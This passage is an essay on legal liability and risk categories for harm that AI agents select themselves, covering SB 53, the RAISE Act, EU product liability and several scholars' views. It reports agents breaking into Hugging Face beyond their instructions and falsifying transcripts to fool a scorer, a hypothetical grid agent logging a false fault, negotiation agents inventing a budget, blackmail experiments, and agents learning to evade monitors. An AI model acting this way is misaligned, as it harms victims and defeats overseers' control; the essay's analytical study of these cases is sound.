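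In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denied that such a gap exists. He argued that holding someone responsible is a flexible set of practices, and that Matthias had treated it as a single practice. People may judge what an act shows about whoever did it, ask for the reasons behind it, or impose consequences. Tigard thought these practices could extend to new technology. After the blackout, for instance, the town could demand an explanation from the utility, and engineers could retrain or restrict the agent.

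Matthias's argument is weakest where it infers that a risk is unpredictable because the act was. A zookeeper can't predict which visitor an escaped tiger will bite, but visitors can still blame her for leaving the cage open. Gervais and Nay make a similar point about AI by focusing on the decision to deploy a system. A company that knows its agents pursue goals in unexpected ways, and puts them in charge of something dangerous without adequate safeguards, may be reckless even if it didn't foresee the exact harm. A company that avoids testing its agents so that it won't find out how they behave may be no better protected, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

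Blaming people for the decision to deploy narrows the gap but does not close it. A manager who recklessly deploys an agent has done something less serious than sabotage, and she can be convicted only if an offence covers her conduct and requires no more than recklessness. Gervais and Nay suggest that legislatures fill the gap with endangerment offences, which, like drink-driving laws, punish people for creating a risk even if no one is hurt. They also warn that overly broad offences could discourage useful technology, and they would keep criminal law as a backstop.

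Tigard is right that people can nearly always respond to a harm in some way. But after a town questions the manager and retrains the agent, there may still be nobody who has to pay for the food that spoiled in its freezers. Courts have long been able to order payment without first deciding who deserves blame.

### Dangerous animals, employees and slaves

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm without proof of fault. In American law it generally applies to the owner of a wild animal such as a tiger. Someone who keeps a dog or a horse is strictly liable only if she knew, or had reason to know, that it was abnormally dangerous for its kind.

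An AI developer would presumably prefer the rule for dogs. But that rule could excuse every developer, because a tendency to cheat on impossible tasks isn't abnormal if all the leading models share it. Treating agents with general tools as wild animals would avoid this. Animal law also usually places the duty on the keeper, not the breeder. In the Hugging Face attack the keeper was OpenAI, which was running the agents, but in the cost-target case it would be the utility. Gervais and Nay point out that people don't engineer animals but do choose an AI system's objectives and architecture. That is a good reason to make the developer share the cost.

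Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if they hired and supervised those employees with every care, and sometimes even if they forbade the act. In the 1862 English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company*, a driver pulled across the path of a rival's omnibus and overturned it. His company had given its drivers written instructions not to obstruct other omnibuses, but it still had to pay, because he had been doing the company's work in a forbidden way. The same could be said of the grid agent, which cut off the town while doing its assigned job of controlling costs.

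An employer usually isn't liable for harm an employee causes while acting purely for his own ends, like a bank clerk who robs a shop in his lunch hour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to succeed at a test that OpenAI had set, so they seem more like the omnibus driver. OpenAI could reply that it gained nothing from the attack. A court would have to decide what the agents were trying to achieve, so functional tests of intention could matter in a lawsuit even if nobody thinks the agents have minds.

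Under the employment rule, a developer would pay for harm caused by its own internal agents, and customers would usually pay for harm caused by the agents they direct. But the rule applies only if the employee acted wrongfully, such as by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, and courts have no settled standard of care for software.

Roman law had rules about harm done by slaves, people with their own intentions whom the law treated as property. If a slave stole or damaged something without the owner's knowledge, the victim could sue the owner, who could either pay or hand the slave over. An owner who had known about the act and could have stopped it had to pay in full. Someone who bought a slave could be sued for what the slave had done under a previous owner. For a slave's business debts, creditors could often recover no more than the value of the *peculium*, a fund that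 the owner let the slave manage.

Surrender would let an AI developer escape liability easily, because it could hand over a copy of its model and keep using the original. The victim would also receive a system that had already proved dangerous. The rule about owners who knew is more useful, because a developer that ignored warnings would lose any cap on its liability. The *peculium* resembles compulsory insurance, which guarantees victims some money but only up to a limit. Gervais and Nay list mandatory insurance and pooled compensation funds among their options. The analogy applies only to payment by owners. Roman courts also punished slaves, often brutally, on the assumption that they were responsible for what they did.

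### Objective standards for people who use AI

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, offer a standard that could fill the gap in the employment rule. They argue that the best reason for examining a person's actual state of mind is to protect human liberty. If people could go to prison for words they never realised were threatening, some would be afraid to speak. Software has no liberty to protect, and the threat of a lawsuit won't make it afraid to speak.

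They therefore propose that courts presume AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Where the law would require proof that a human acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain and use an AI program would have to meet a standard of reasonable care. In general, nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI.

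Reasonable care can be expressed as a comparison of costs. In a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is careless for omitting a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a lock that makes a town-wide blackout impossible costs the utility $50,000 a year. Without it, the agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a blackout that costs residents $4 million. The expected loss is 0.02 × $4 million = $80,000, so the utility is negligent if it doesn't fit the lock.

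If the chance is only 1%, the expected loss falls to $40,000 and the utility can reasonably do without the lock. If a blackout happens anyway, the residents bear the $4 million loss. Under strict liability, the utility still wouldn't buy the lock, but it would have to compensate them.

The result depends on *P*, which is very hard to estimate for an agent that may behave differently when it recognises a test. Under strict liability, a court doesn't need to estimate *P*. The company, which usually knows more about its system than the court does, has to decide how much to spend on safety. But careful developers also pay for harm they couldn't reasonably have prevented, and some may not offer useful products as a result. Ayres and Balkin usually apply a reasonableness standard, but they keep strict liability where the law already imposes it on humans.

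Their two detailed examples, defamation and copyright, concern text that models write. When a model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, they compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. The same comparison can apply to agents. A grid agent without a lock is arguably a badly designed product whether it cuts off the town by mistake or on purpose.

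### Europe's revised Product Liability Directive

European law already makes manufacturers pay for defective products without proof of carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, extends this to software, including AI systems, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. When technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume either one if the claimant shows that it is likely.

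When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. On compensation, at least, this is the opposite of Matthias's conclusion, because the manufacturer can't use the machine's learning as an excuse. The wording about unexpected behaviour also helps with a system like the grid agent, which may learn nothing after sale and still work out a plan that nobody anticipated.

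Manufacturers can usually avoid liability if the defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product, but not if it came from software or updates under their control. They can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has excluded that defence.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, including death, injury and damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work. If a court found the grid agent defective, a resident could recover the cost of her spoiled food. Hugging Face couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of its cleanup, because it is a company. The European Commission proposed separate rules for fault-based claims involving AI in 2022, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw them.

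### Attribution, law-following and enforcement

Gervais and Nay think courts should look more closely at how an AI system behaves. They separate three questions that people often treat as one: whether the system is a legal person, whether a court can attribute its conduct to someone, and how society should manage the risk and compensate victims. A court can attribute a system's conduct to someone without making the system a legal person. For example, it can treat a chatbot's false promise as the company's own without giving the chatbot a right to own property or to sue.

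One paper lists five factors that would support treating an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They are how much initiative the system takes, whether it persists when something gets in its way, whether people can explain its behaviour afterwards, whether its design leads people to rely on it, and how dangerous the setting is. The same conduct might count as intentional in a suit for compensation but not in a criminal trial.

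They report two experiments to support this. In 50 trials, AI agents that faced repeated failures during a task changed their methods but kept pursuing the same goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents used tactics nobody had given them, such as inventing a budget limit to get a better price. A company that sends such an agent to negotiate would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the agent lying.

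Claude Code designed, ran and provisionally evaluated the experiments with little human steering, so they need independent replication. Persistence helps to show that an agent has a goal, but not which effects of its plan the agent intends.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing legal duties directly on AI agents. In high-stakes settings, especially government, the law would require developers to design agents that refuse to break important laws even when the people they work for order them to. The paper argues that current models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts, so future agents could look up the law and even consult a lawyer in hard cases. Earlier writers had imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code.

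The article is mainly concerned with misuse. Officials often have legal immunity, so the threat of a lawsuit may not stop one who orders an agent to do something illegal. A human employee might refuse, but an agent that simply obeys, which the article calls an "AI henchman", would not. Designing agents to follow the law would also help against autonomous harm, since a law-following grid agent wouldn't falsify safety records to meet a cost target.

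It is difficult to make agents obey even the rules they understand. In the Hugging Face attack, many agents wrote that they were exceeding their instructions and carried on. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want agents to have a strong motivation to obey the law as one of their "basic drives", but no developer can yet guarantee that training will produce it. Someone will still have to pay for the harm when that motivation fails, and O'Keefe and colleagues present their proposal as a complement to employer-style liability. Their position may in practice be closer to Gervais and Nay's than it first appears, because a duty placed on an agent has an effect only if somebody makes its developers comply.

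The economist Shruti Rajagopalan thinks the practical problem is finding someone to hold to account, which the argument about legal status misses. She notes in a 2026 paper (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*) that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to companies and Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. An AI agent may act with no such person behind it.

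Rajagopalan distinguishes three kinds of deployment. In the first, one firm builds and runs the agent; in the second, separate but known firms do; in the third, neither the builder nor the operator can be identified. She tests five kinds of liability, including negligence and strict liability, and finds that all fail in the third kind of deployment. Making the agent a legal person wouldn't help, since it would have no assets to pay with and nobody to represent it. She instead proposes a scheme based on the regulation of aircraft, ships, drones and lorries. An airliner, for example, carries a registration mark that leads to an owner, the owner carries insurance, and an authority can ground the aircraft. Her scheme has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's life, and suspension.

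Regulators can enforce such rules for airliners partly because an airliner is large and needs an airport. A copied model needs only a rented computer, and people inclined to run an agent anonymously are especially unlikely to register it. Requiring cloud companies to check registrations might reduce this problem, but not among people who run agents on their own machines. The 2026 incidents don't test her hardest case, because OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own agents and it was clear whom to question.

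### California's SB 53, clause by clause

These proposals would mostly determine who pays for a harm or is held responsible for it. American states that have passed laws on advanced AI have focused on disclosure. California passed the first of these laws, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which its governor signed in September 2025.

The text of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA's database of AI laws covers developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main concept is catastrophic risk, a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things.

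1. It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This is mainly a clause about misuse.
2. It acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

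The last two come close to describing autonomous harm, but the clause on unsupervised conduct is hard to apply. Murder differs from an accidental killing mainly in the killer's state of mind, and the act doesn't specify whether the imagined human has the model's reasons. If a court compares only outward conduct, it can't distinguish an agent that cuts the power to a ventilator by mistake from one that does it on purpose. If it also compares reasons, it will need something like Ward and colleagues' test for intention. Cyberattacks avoid this problem because the clause lists them separately, without comparing the model to a human.

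The clause also depends on supervision, which is separate from who wanted the harm. It might cover a criminal who orders an agent to rob a bank's customers and then leaves it unsupervised, even though this is misuse. It might not cover the GTG-1002 campaign, because people approved each major step.

A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its internal risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

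All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
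- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the concessions that lawmakers made to opponents of a stricter version. They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, and narrowed the definitions of some incidents to those that cause harm. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the act does not provide compensation for victims.

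Victims can still sue under other laws. A separate California statute, AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. AB 316 therefore removes the simplest way to exploit the responsibility gap, but courts still have to deal with Matthias's point about prediction.

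### New York's RAISE Act before and after its amendment

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in 2025. An amending bill, S8828, replaces that text with a very different version that takes effect on 1 January 2027. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) has the original text, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the amending bill. A summary of the law by the risk and insurance publisher IRMI gives the same reporting deadlines and penalties as the amending bill.

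| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
| Unsupervised conduct | Cyberattacks, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft | Any act that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Same as SB 53 |
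| Behaviour no user requested | Not reportable in itself | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Not reportable in itself |
| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing a model | No | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The version passed in 2025 came closest to recognising the third category. Its list of safety incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Such behaviour counted even if nobody was hurt, as long as it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm", the act's term for a catastrophe on the scale shown in the table. But the definition of critical harm made the problem of mens rea worse, because it referred to crimes that require intent,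 recklessness or gross negligence without explaining how to find any of these in a model.

The amended act drops both provisions and largely copies California's definitions. It also gives developers more time to prepare, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The closer match will make compliance simpler for companies subject to both laws, but the amendment removed the only one of these definitions that covered unrequested behaviour before it did great damage.

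The amendment added one duty that resembles Rajagopalan's first layers. A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that names its main owners and three people officials can contact. Neither version of the act lets victims sue under it, and both allow a developer to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. A developer might describe its own model's choice as such a factor, though a court might well reject that.

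### Whether the 2026 incidents meet the definitions

The attack on Hugging Face fits the conduct that SB 53 describes. It was a cyberattack, the agents carried it out without meaningful human supervision, and they had escaped their developer's control. But nobody died, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion, so it wasn't a catastrophe under the law. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

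Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident clearly don't apply, because they require death, injury or catastrophic harm. It is less clear whether the fourth, which covers deception, applies. METR published its findings about falsified transcripts later that month, after Snow had spoken. The agents were trying to fool a scorer that they thought would catch them cheating, and the scorer is arguably a form of monitoring. The test was designed to measure hacking, so the exception for tests that elicit deception probably wouldn't apply. Hundreds of agents jointly attacking a real company is at least some evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

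OpenAI would have good replies. The falsified entries that METR found were small trials, and there may have been no monitoring to subvert, because the transcript check apparently didn't exist. The Institute for Law & AI examined the reporting duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, and concluded that the answer "seems far from clear". The version of the RAISE Act passed in 2025 would probably have required a report within 72 hours, because no user had asked for the attack. But New York had replaced that version by July, and the replacement was not yet in force.

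The other incidents fit less well. Anthropic's models also broke into real organisations, but no deaths or injuries are known, and Anthropic attributes the breaches to misconfigured tests, not to the models deceiving the company. Blackmail would be extortion if a human did it, but the victim in the blackmail experiment was fictional and the scenario was built to provoke misconduct. The grid agent's blackout would also fall short unless it killed or injured someone. If a patient on a ventilator died, the developer might have to report the blackout as a loss of control.

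A company's duty to follow its published framework doesn't depend on what its agents intended. If OpenAI's framework promised safeguards for internal tests and the company didn't apply them, it could face a penalty even though the attack fell below every threshold.

OpenAI has asked California for a stricter law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face even if nobody died, and without an inquiry into the system's reasons, but it wouldn't cover an agent that cuts off a town. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that OpenAI had opposed the law it now wants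 to strengthen. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has called its failure to cover the attack a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into OpenAI over the breach, according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with Bonta that requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Bonta has also said he is watching whether the industry complies with state consumer protection, data security and privacy laws, which apply to far smaller harms than SB 53 does.

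## Arguments for and against a separate category

Regulators can often deal with an AI agent's harmful act without deciding whether the agent chose it. OpenAI's proposed change to SB 53, for example, would cover a break-in whatever the agent's reasons. If rules can work this way, a separate category for harm that a system chooses needs some other justification. The usual justification is that the category helps people choose safeguards.

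### The argument from different safeguards

The argument has four premises.

1. People should keep risks apart if the risks need different safeguards.
2. Safeguards against misuse act on people, by denying them the means to do harm or deterring them from trying.
3. Safeguards against side effects act on exposure and knowledge, by finding out what a hazard does and limiting contact with it.
4. Neither kind of safeguard is enough when the system itself selects the harm.

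If all four are true, people should keep harm that a system selects apart from both misuse and side effects.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly divide risks partly by who the adversary is, because stopping a hostile person takes different measures from stopping a hostile AI. In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI. A mistake has no adversary, and the risk comes mainly from the complexity of the real world. They argue that standard safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce this risk, as it does for human mistakes.

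A system can be an adversary in this sense without hating anyone. In the cost-target case, the grid agent that blacked out a town to save money worked against the utility by logging a false equipment fault. A safeguard that relies on accurate logs would fail against that agent, as it would against a dishonest employee.

The premise that risks should be kept apart holds for people choosing safeguards. Water puts out burning wood but spreads burning oil, so firefighters need to know what is on fire. But a town doesn't need a separate fire brigade for each fuel, and the owner of a burnt house may not care what fuelled the fire. Shah and colleagues built DeepMind's grouping around safeguards, so it can't show that this is the best way to divide risks for every purpose.

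Most safeguards against misuse act on people, but some act on the technology or its possible targets. Companies repair the software flaws that attackers exploit, and these repairs work equally well against criminals and AI agents. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but this helps less in the third category because it relies on the model to stop the user. In the cost-target case, nobody made a harmful request, and the model came up with the plan itself.

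The three power cuts show how far the safeguards overlap.

| Safeguard | Intruder gives the order | Agent lacks a maintenance record | Agent cuts power to save money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking who is giving orders | Helps | No help | No help |
| Training the agent to refuse harmful orders | Helps | No help | Helps only if the agent judges its own plans the same way |
| Passing on maintenance records | No help | Helps | No help |
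| Monitoring the agent for concealment | Little help | Little help | Helps |
| A lock that prevents a town-wide switch-off | Helps | No help | Helps |
| Backup generators at the hospital | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm |

Checking users and supplying missing records do nothing about the agent that cuts power to save money. The lock and the generators help, but a utility could buy both without knowing about a third category.

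The premise about side effects fits leaded petrol and DDT well. DeepMind's further claim, that ordinary engineering is enough when there is no adversary, is harder to judge. Shah and colleagues say that existing practices have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, but they admit that this is partly because they set a very high bar for "severe", which means large enough to damage humanity significantly. The two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, fall far below that bar. Leaded petrol might have met it. Nobody sold it in order to poison children, but the ordinary remedy could not prevent the harm during the decades governments took to apply it.

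The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to the premise that neither kind of safeguard is enough. OpenAI had no malicious user to ban, and better information would probably not have stopped agents that often knew they were outside their assignment. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), one agent decided against deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's infrastructure because of "huge ethical risks", but kept using the access it had gained.

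However, proper isolation, an old safeguard, would have stopped the attack. The premise is therefore too strong if it means that no existing safeguard will work. It is more plausible as a claim about how people must use safeguards once the system can look for ways around them.

For example, suppose a developer trains the grid agent by penalising it whenever a monitor catches it falsifying a log. The agent can avoid the penalty by no longer falsifying logs or by learning to falsify them in ways the monitor misses, and the training rewards both equally. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may want to keep the monitor's findings out of training, even though using them looks like the obvious fix. A lift engineer doesn't face this problem when correcting a cable that failed inspection, but employers face a version of it, because staff can learn what the auditors check.

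### Whether the risk is new

Another argument for separation is that people have long experience of misuse and arms races, but not of machines that get out of control. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) examine three ways AI might threaten humanity's survival: people might lose control of it, rival powers might race to develop it, or someone might use it as a weapon. They focus mostly on loss of control because they consider it new to AI, whereas races and weapons resemble familiar problems with nuclear arms.

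Vold and Harris set out the reasoning behind this fear step by step. Someone could build an AI with a decisive advantage over human intelligence, and people might then be unable to control it. A system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, so a very capable system could have goals that conflict with human values. Almost any goal would also give it reason to pursue certain subgoals, such as improving its own abilities, and some of these would probably be bad for people. It follows only that someone could build an AI that threatens humanity's existence, and they stress that the argument supports a low-probability, indirect threat.

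Even if the problem is new, it may not need a new category. Vold and Harris treat the control problem as a type of accident. They separately discuss whether an AI might turn malicious, which they say would be unlike any earlier technology. They doubt this would happen because they think deliberate malice would require something like consciousness. The third category doesn't require malice, since the grid agent can choose a blackout simply for its effect on costs.

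It is also debatable how new the problem is. People have always had to manage employees and animals with aims of their own. But an AI system with its own aims is a manufactured product, which a company can copy thousands of times and sell to people who expect it to behave like other products.

Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021) describes advice that Andrew Grotto, Gregory Falco and Iliana Maifeld-Carucci gave the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was about to write a risk framework for AI. They recommended a "rebuttable presumption" that AI risks are extensions of older technological risks unless someone proves otherwise. Grotto pointed out that credit scoring could discriminate by race long before lenders used AI, and that courts already had liability rules for automated systems. He also expected AI to operate inside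 existing systems, so he thought keeping its risks in a separate "silo" would only complicate matters.

Presuming that existing frameworks are adequate sensibly puts the burden of proof on those who propose a new category, and it leaves room for a third category if the evidence supports one. Grotto and his colleagues wanted the institute to begin by finding where existing frameworks fall short. Security teams, for instance, normally catalogue software flaws so that users can install repairs, but a weakness in an AI model may be inherent in how the model learned its task. Existing frameworks arguably also fall short when a model behaves better because it detects a test, which hardly anyone had seen in 2021. The presumption still holds for biased lending software. A utility can also add a heading for the third category to its existing safety checklist without creating a silo.

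### What listeners assume

A third argument, about being understood, comes from a dispute that the AI researcher David Krueger started on the forum LessWrong. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objected to sorting existential risks from AI into accidents and misuse. He added in the comments that the distinction was hardly ever useful.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, replied that he needed words to distinguish two scenarios in which an AI kills everyone, one where the people who switched it on wanted this and one where they didn't. He said that ordinary listeners often assume he means the first, however often he corrects them, though experts might think it too silly to mention. These listeners find a villain with a powerful machine realistic, but a machine that does something nobody wanted sounds to them like science fiction.

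The misunderstanding leads people to the wrong safeguards. Someone who assumes a malicious person is responsible will want AI companies to check their customers, but those checks would not have stopped agents that OpenAI was running in its own test.

Byrnes was describing his own conversations, though another commenter had noticed the same misconception. Krueger expected different mistakes. He said that unless speakers also mention the incentives that lead companies to take risks, people will imagine either an AI that becomes conscious and "goes rogue" or a dull technical fault. Nobody in the discussion had survey evidence, so it is hard to say which mistake was more common in 2023.

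By 2026 the idea of a "rogue" AI had become much more familiar, because news reports used the word for the OpenAI agents. A name for the third category now has to correct both the idea that a human villain caused the harm and the idea that a resentful machine did. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier corrects both for computer security without using a technical term. He separates attacks on AI systems, attacks that people carry out with the help of AI, and break-ins that AIs commit by themselves, "not even maliciously". He considers the last of these the strangest and potentially the most destabilising.

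### Krueger on negligence and competition

Krueger objects that "misuse" and "accident" both misdescribe how a catastrophe would probably happen. He thinks most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change, and he expects companies to deploy AI negligently unless regulation stops them. He rejects "misuse" because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, and "accident" because it makes an obvious danger sound unpredictable and so excuses people who should have known better. He thinks people accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves, which neither word describes.

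Several commenters disagreed about whether "accident" implies that nobody is to blame. Byrnes noted that Americans speak of the Three Mile Island accident, and that the official commission, which had "accident" in its name, still assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, said that people call the Boeing 737 Max crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" was the word that suggested nobody in particular had done wrong, which Krueger called a good point. Olivier Coutu, however, said that road safety specialists are giving up the word "accident" because drivers use it to excuse themselves.

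Replacing "accident" with "recklessness" would cause other problems. Rob Bensinger thought that researchers who heard about "recklessness risk" would examine their own feelings, find nothing reckless, and conclude that the warning was for somebody else. They would also focus on people's attitudes when they should focus on what the AI might do.

Krueger later clarified that he objected mainly to using the two words as if every risk had to be one or the other. Adding a third category fixes that but doesn't fully resolve his objection, because "the system chose it" can distract from negligence as easily as "it was an accident" can. The best reply is that what selected an act and why people allowed it are separate questions, and an investigator can record both answers. If the utility skipped a safety review of its grid agent because a rival was cutting prices, the investigator can record the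 blackout as autonomous harm and the competitive pressure as a structural cause.

Krueger would probably not be satisfied with this. When Byrnes asked whether he would accept a neutral phrase for harm that the people who ran the AI's code hadn't wanted, Krueger answered that even this would leave out risks that don't come from somebody deciding to run a single program. He also worried that people would conclude that developers just need to be more careful, when competition pushes them to be less careful. Both points are good reasons to investigate the pressures on a company after an incident, but it is still just as useful to know what the company's AI agent was trying to do.

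### Narayanan and Kapoor on speculative risk

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that misalignment differs from accidents and misuse, but deny that it needs its own main line of defence. They define a misaligned AI as one that acts against the intent of its developer or user. This differs from misuse because no user intends harm, and from an accident because nothing malfunctions. The system follows its design or instructions, but these don't match what people wanted.

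Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences against both misuse and misalignment should be outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email often has no information about whether it is helping a marketer or a fraudster, so training it to refuse fraud works poorly. Email filters and browser warnings work against the fraud whoever wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, and expect stronger infrastructure and better cybersecurity, for example, to protect people from misaligned systems too. The hospital's generators show the appeal, since they keep patients alive in all three power cuts.

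They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and more measurements could show which. The uncertainty about nuclear war is different because it comes from how the future will unfold, and more observation probably won't remove it.

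A calculation with invented numbers shows why this could matter for policy. Suppose an asteroid has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, and a defence that would certainly stop it costs 10. The expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, so the defence is worth buying. But suppose that an observation costing 1 would settle whether the asteroid will hit, in time to build the defence if it will. Observing first has an expected cost of

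1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.2

which is much less than 10. A speculative risk is therefore a good reason to do research before paying for expensive protection.

This depends on the answer arriving in time. Shah and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which developers have to prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause them. The evidence may also be less reliable than a telescope's observations of an asteroid, because an AI system may be able to tell when it is being observed and act differently. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects their claims that people can group some risks as "speculative" and give them low priority, and that control is enough to limit the danger without alignment.

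Narayanan and Kapoor are relatively confident because of how organisations adopt technology. In their example, someone sends a robot to the shop for paperclips "as quickly as possible". If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted such a machine with important decisions. They regard deception by AI systems as an important engineering problem that developers can work on with better detection tools, including AI.

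OpenAI's conduct in the months before the Hugging Face attack is evidence against part of this. It restarted its tests without having stopped its agents from setting up message boards, which suggests that an owner under pressure may switch the robot back on. But the outcome was far from catastrophic, and it led OpenAI to pause some of its training, so Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that organisations were still learning from small failures.

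Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in September 2026 with another essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. It says that AI safety researchers mostly saw the incidents as a crisis for alignment, while security professionals mostly blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the security professionals that OpenAI didn't protect its systems adequately and that known methods would have prevented the attack. They also say that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do.

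But they call controlling agents an unsolved problem that requires more than applying 30-year-old security methods, and say people will be able to control more capable agents only with enough investment. They want research into better controls, usable tools based on existing methods, and changes within companies so that staff use them. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up with what agents can do.

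This nearly concedes the most doubtful premise of the argument from safeguards, that existing protections won't be enough when the system selects the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor still reject the idea that alignment alone could prevent such incidents, and they doubt some of the more alarming forecasts. But someone can accept all of this and keep the third category, because research on controlling agents needs a description of what the controls are for. The word "speculative" applied only to catastrophic misalignment, and agents have already caused smaller harms of this kind.

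### Nielsen on power

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means systems that outperform people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025), a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues that the main danger is the power such systems would confer, whether people or out-of-control machines use it. He thinks that arguing over whether machines will escape control misses this danger.

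Nielsen begins with a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligent system to design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. The system's developer may have trained it to refuse, but armies and others will want systems without such limits, and removing the limits may be cheap. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus.

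This example draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis. In his version of it, Nielsen asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill most of humanity. If there is, machines that speed up science could help people find it sooner. Making the machines perfectly obedient would not reduce this danger, because people can always use a deep understanding of nature for both good and bad ends.

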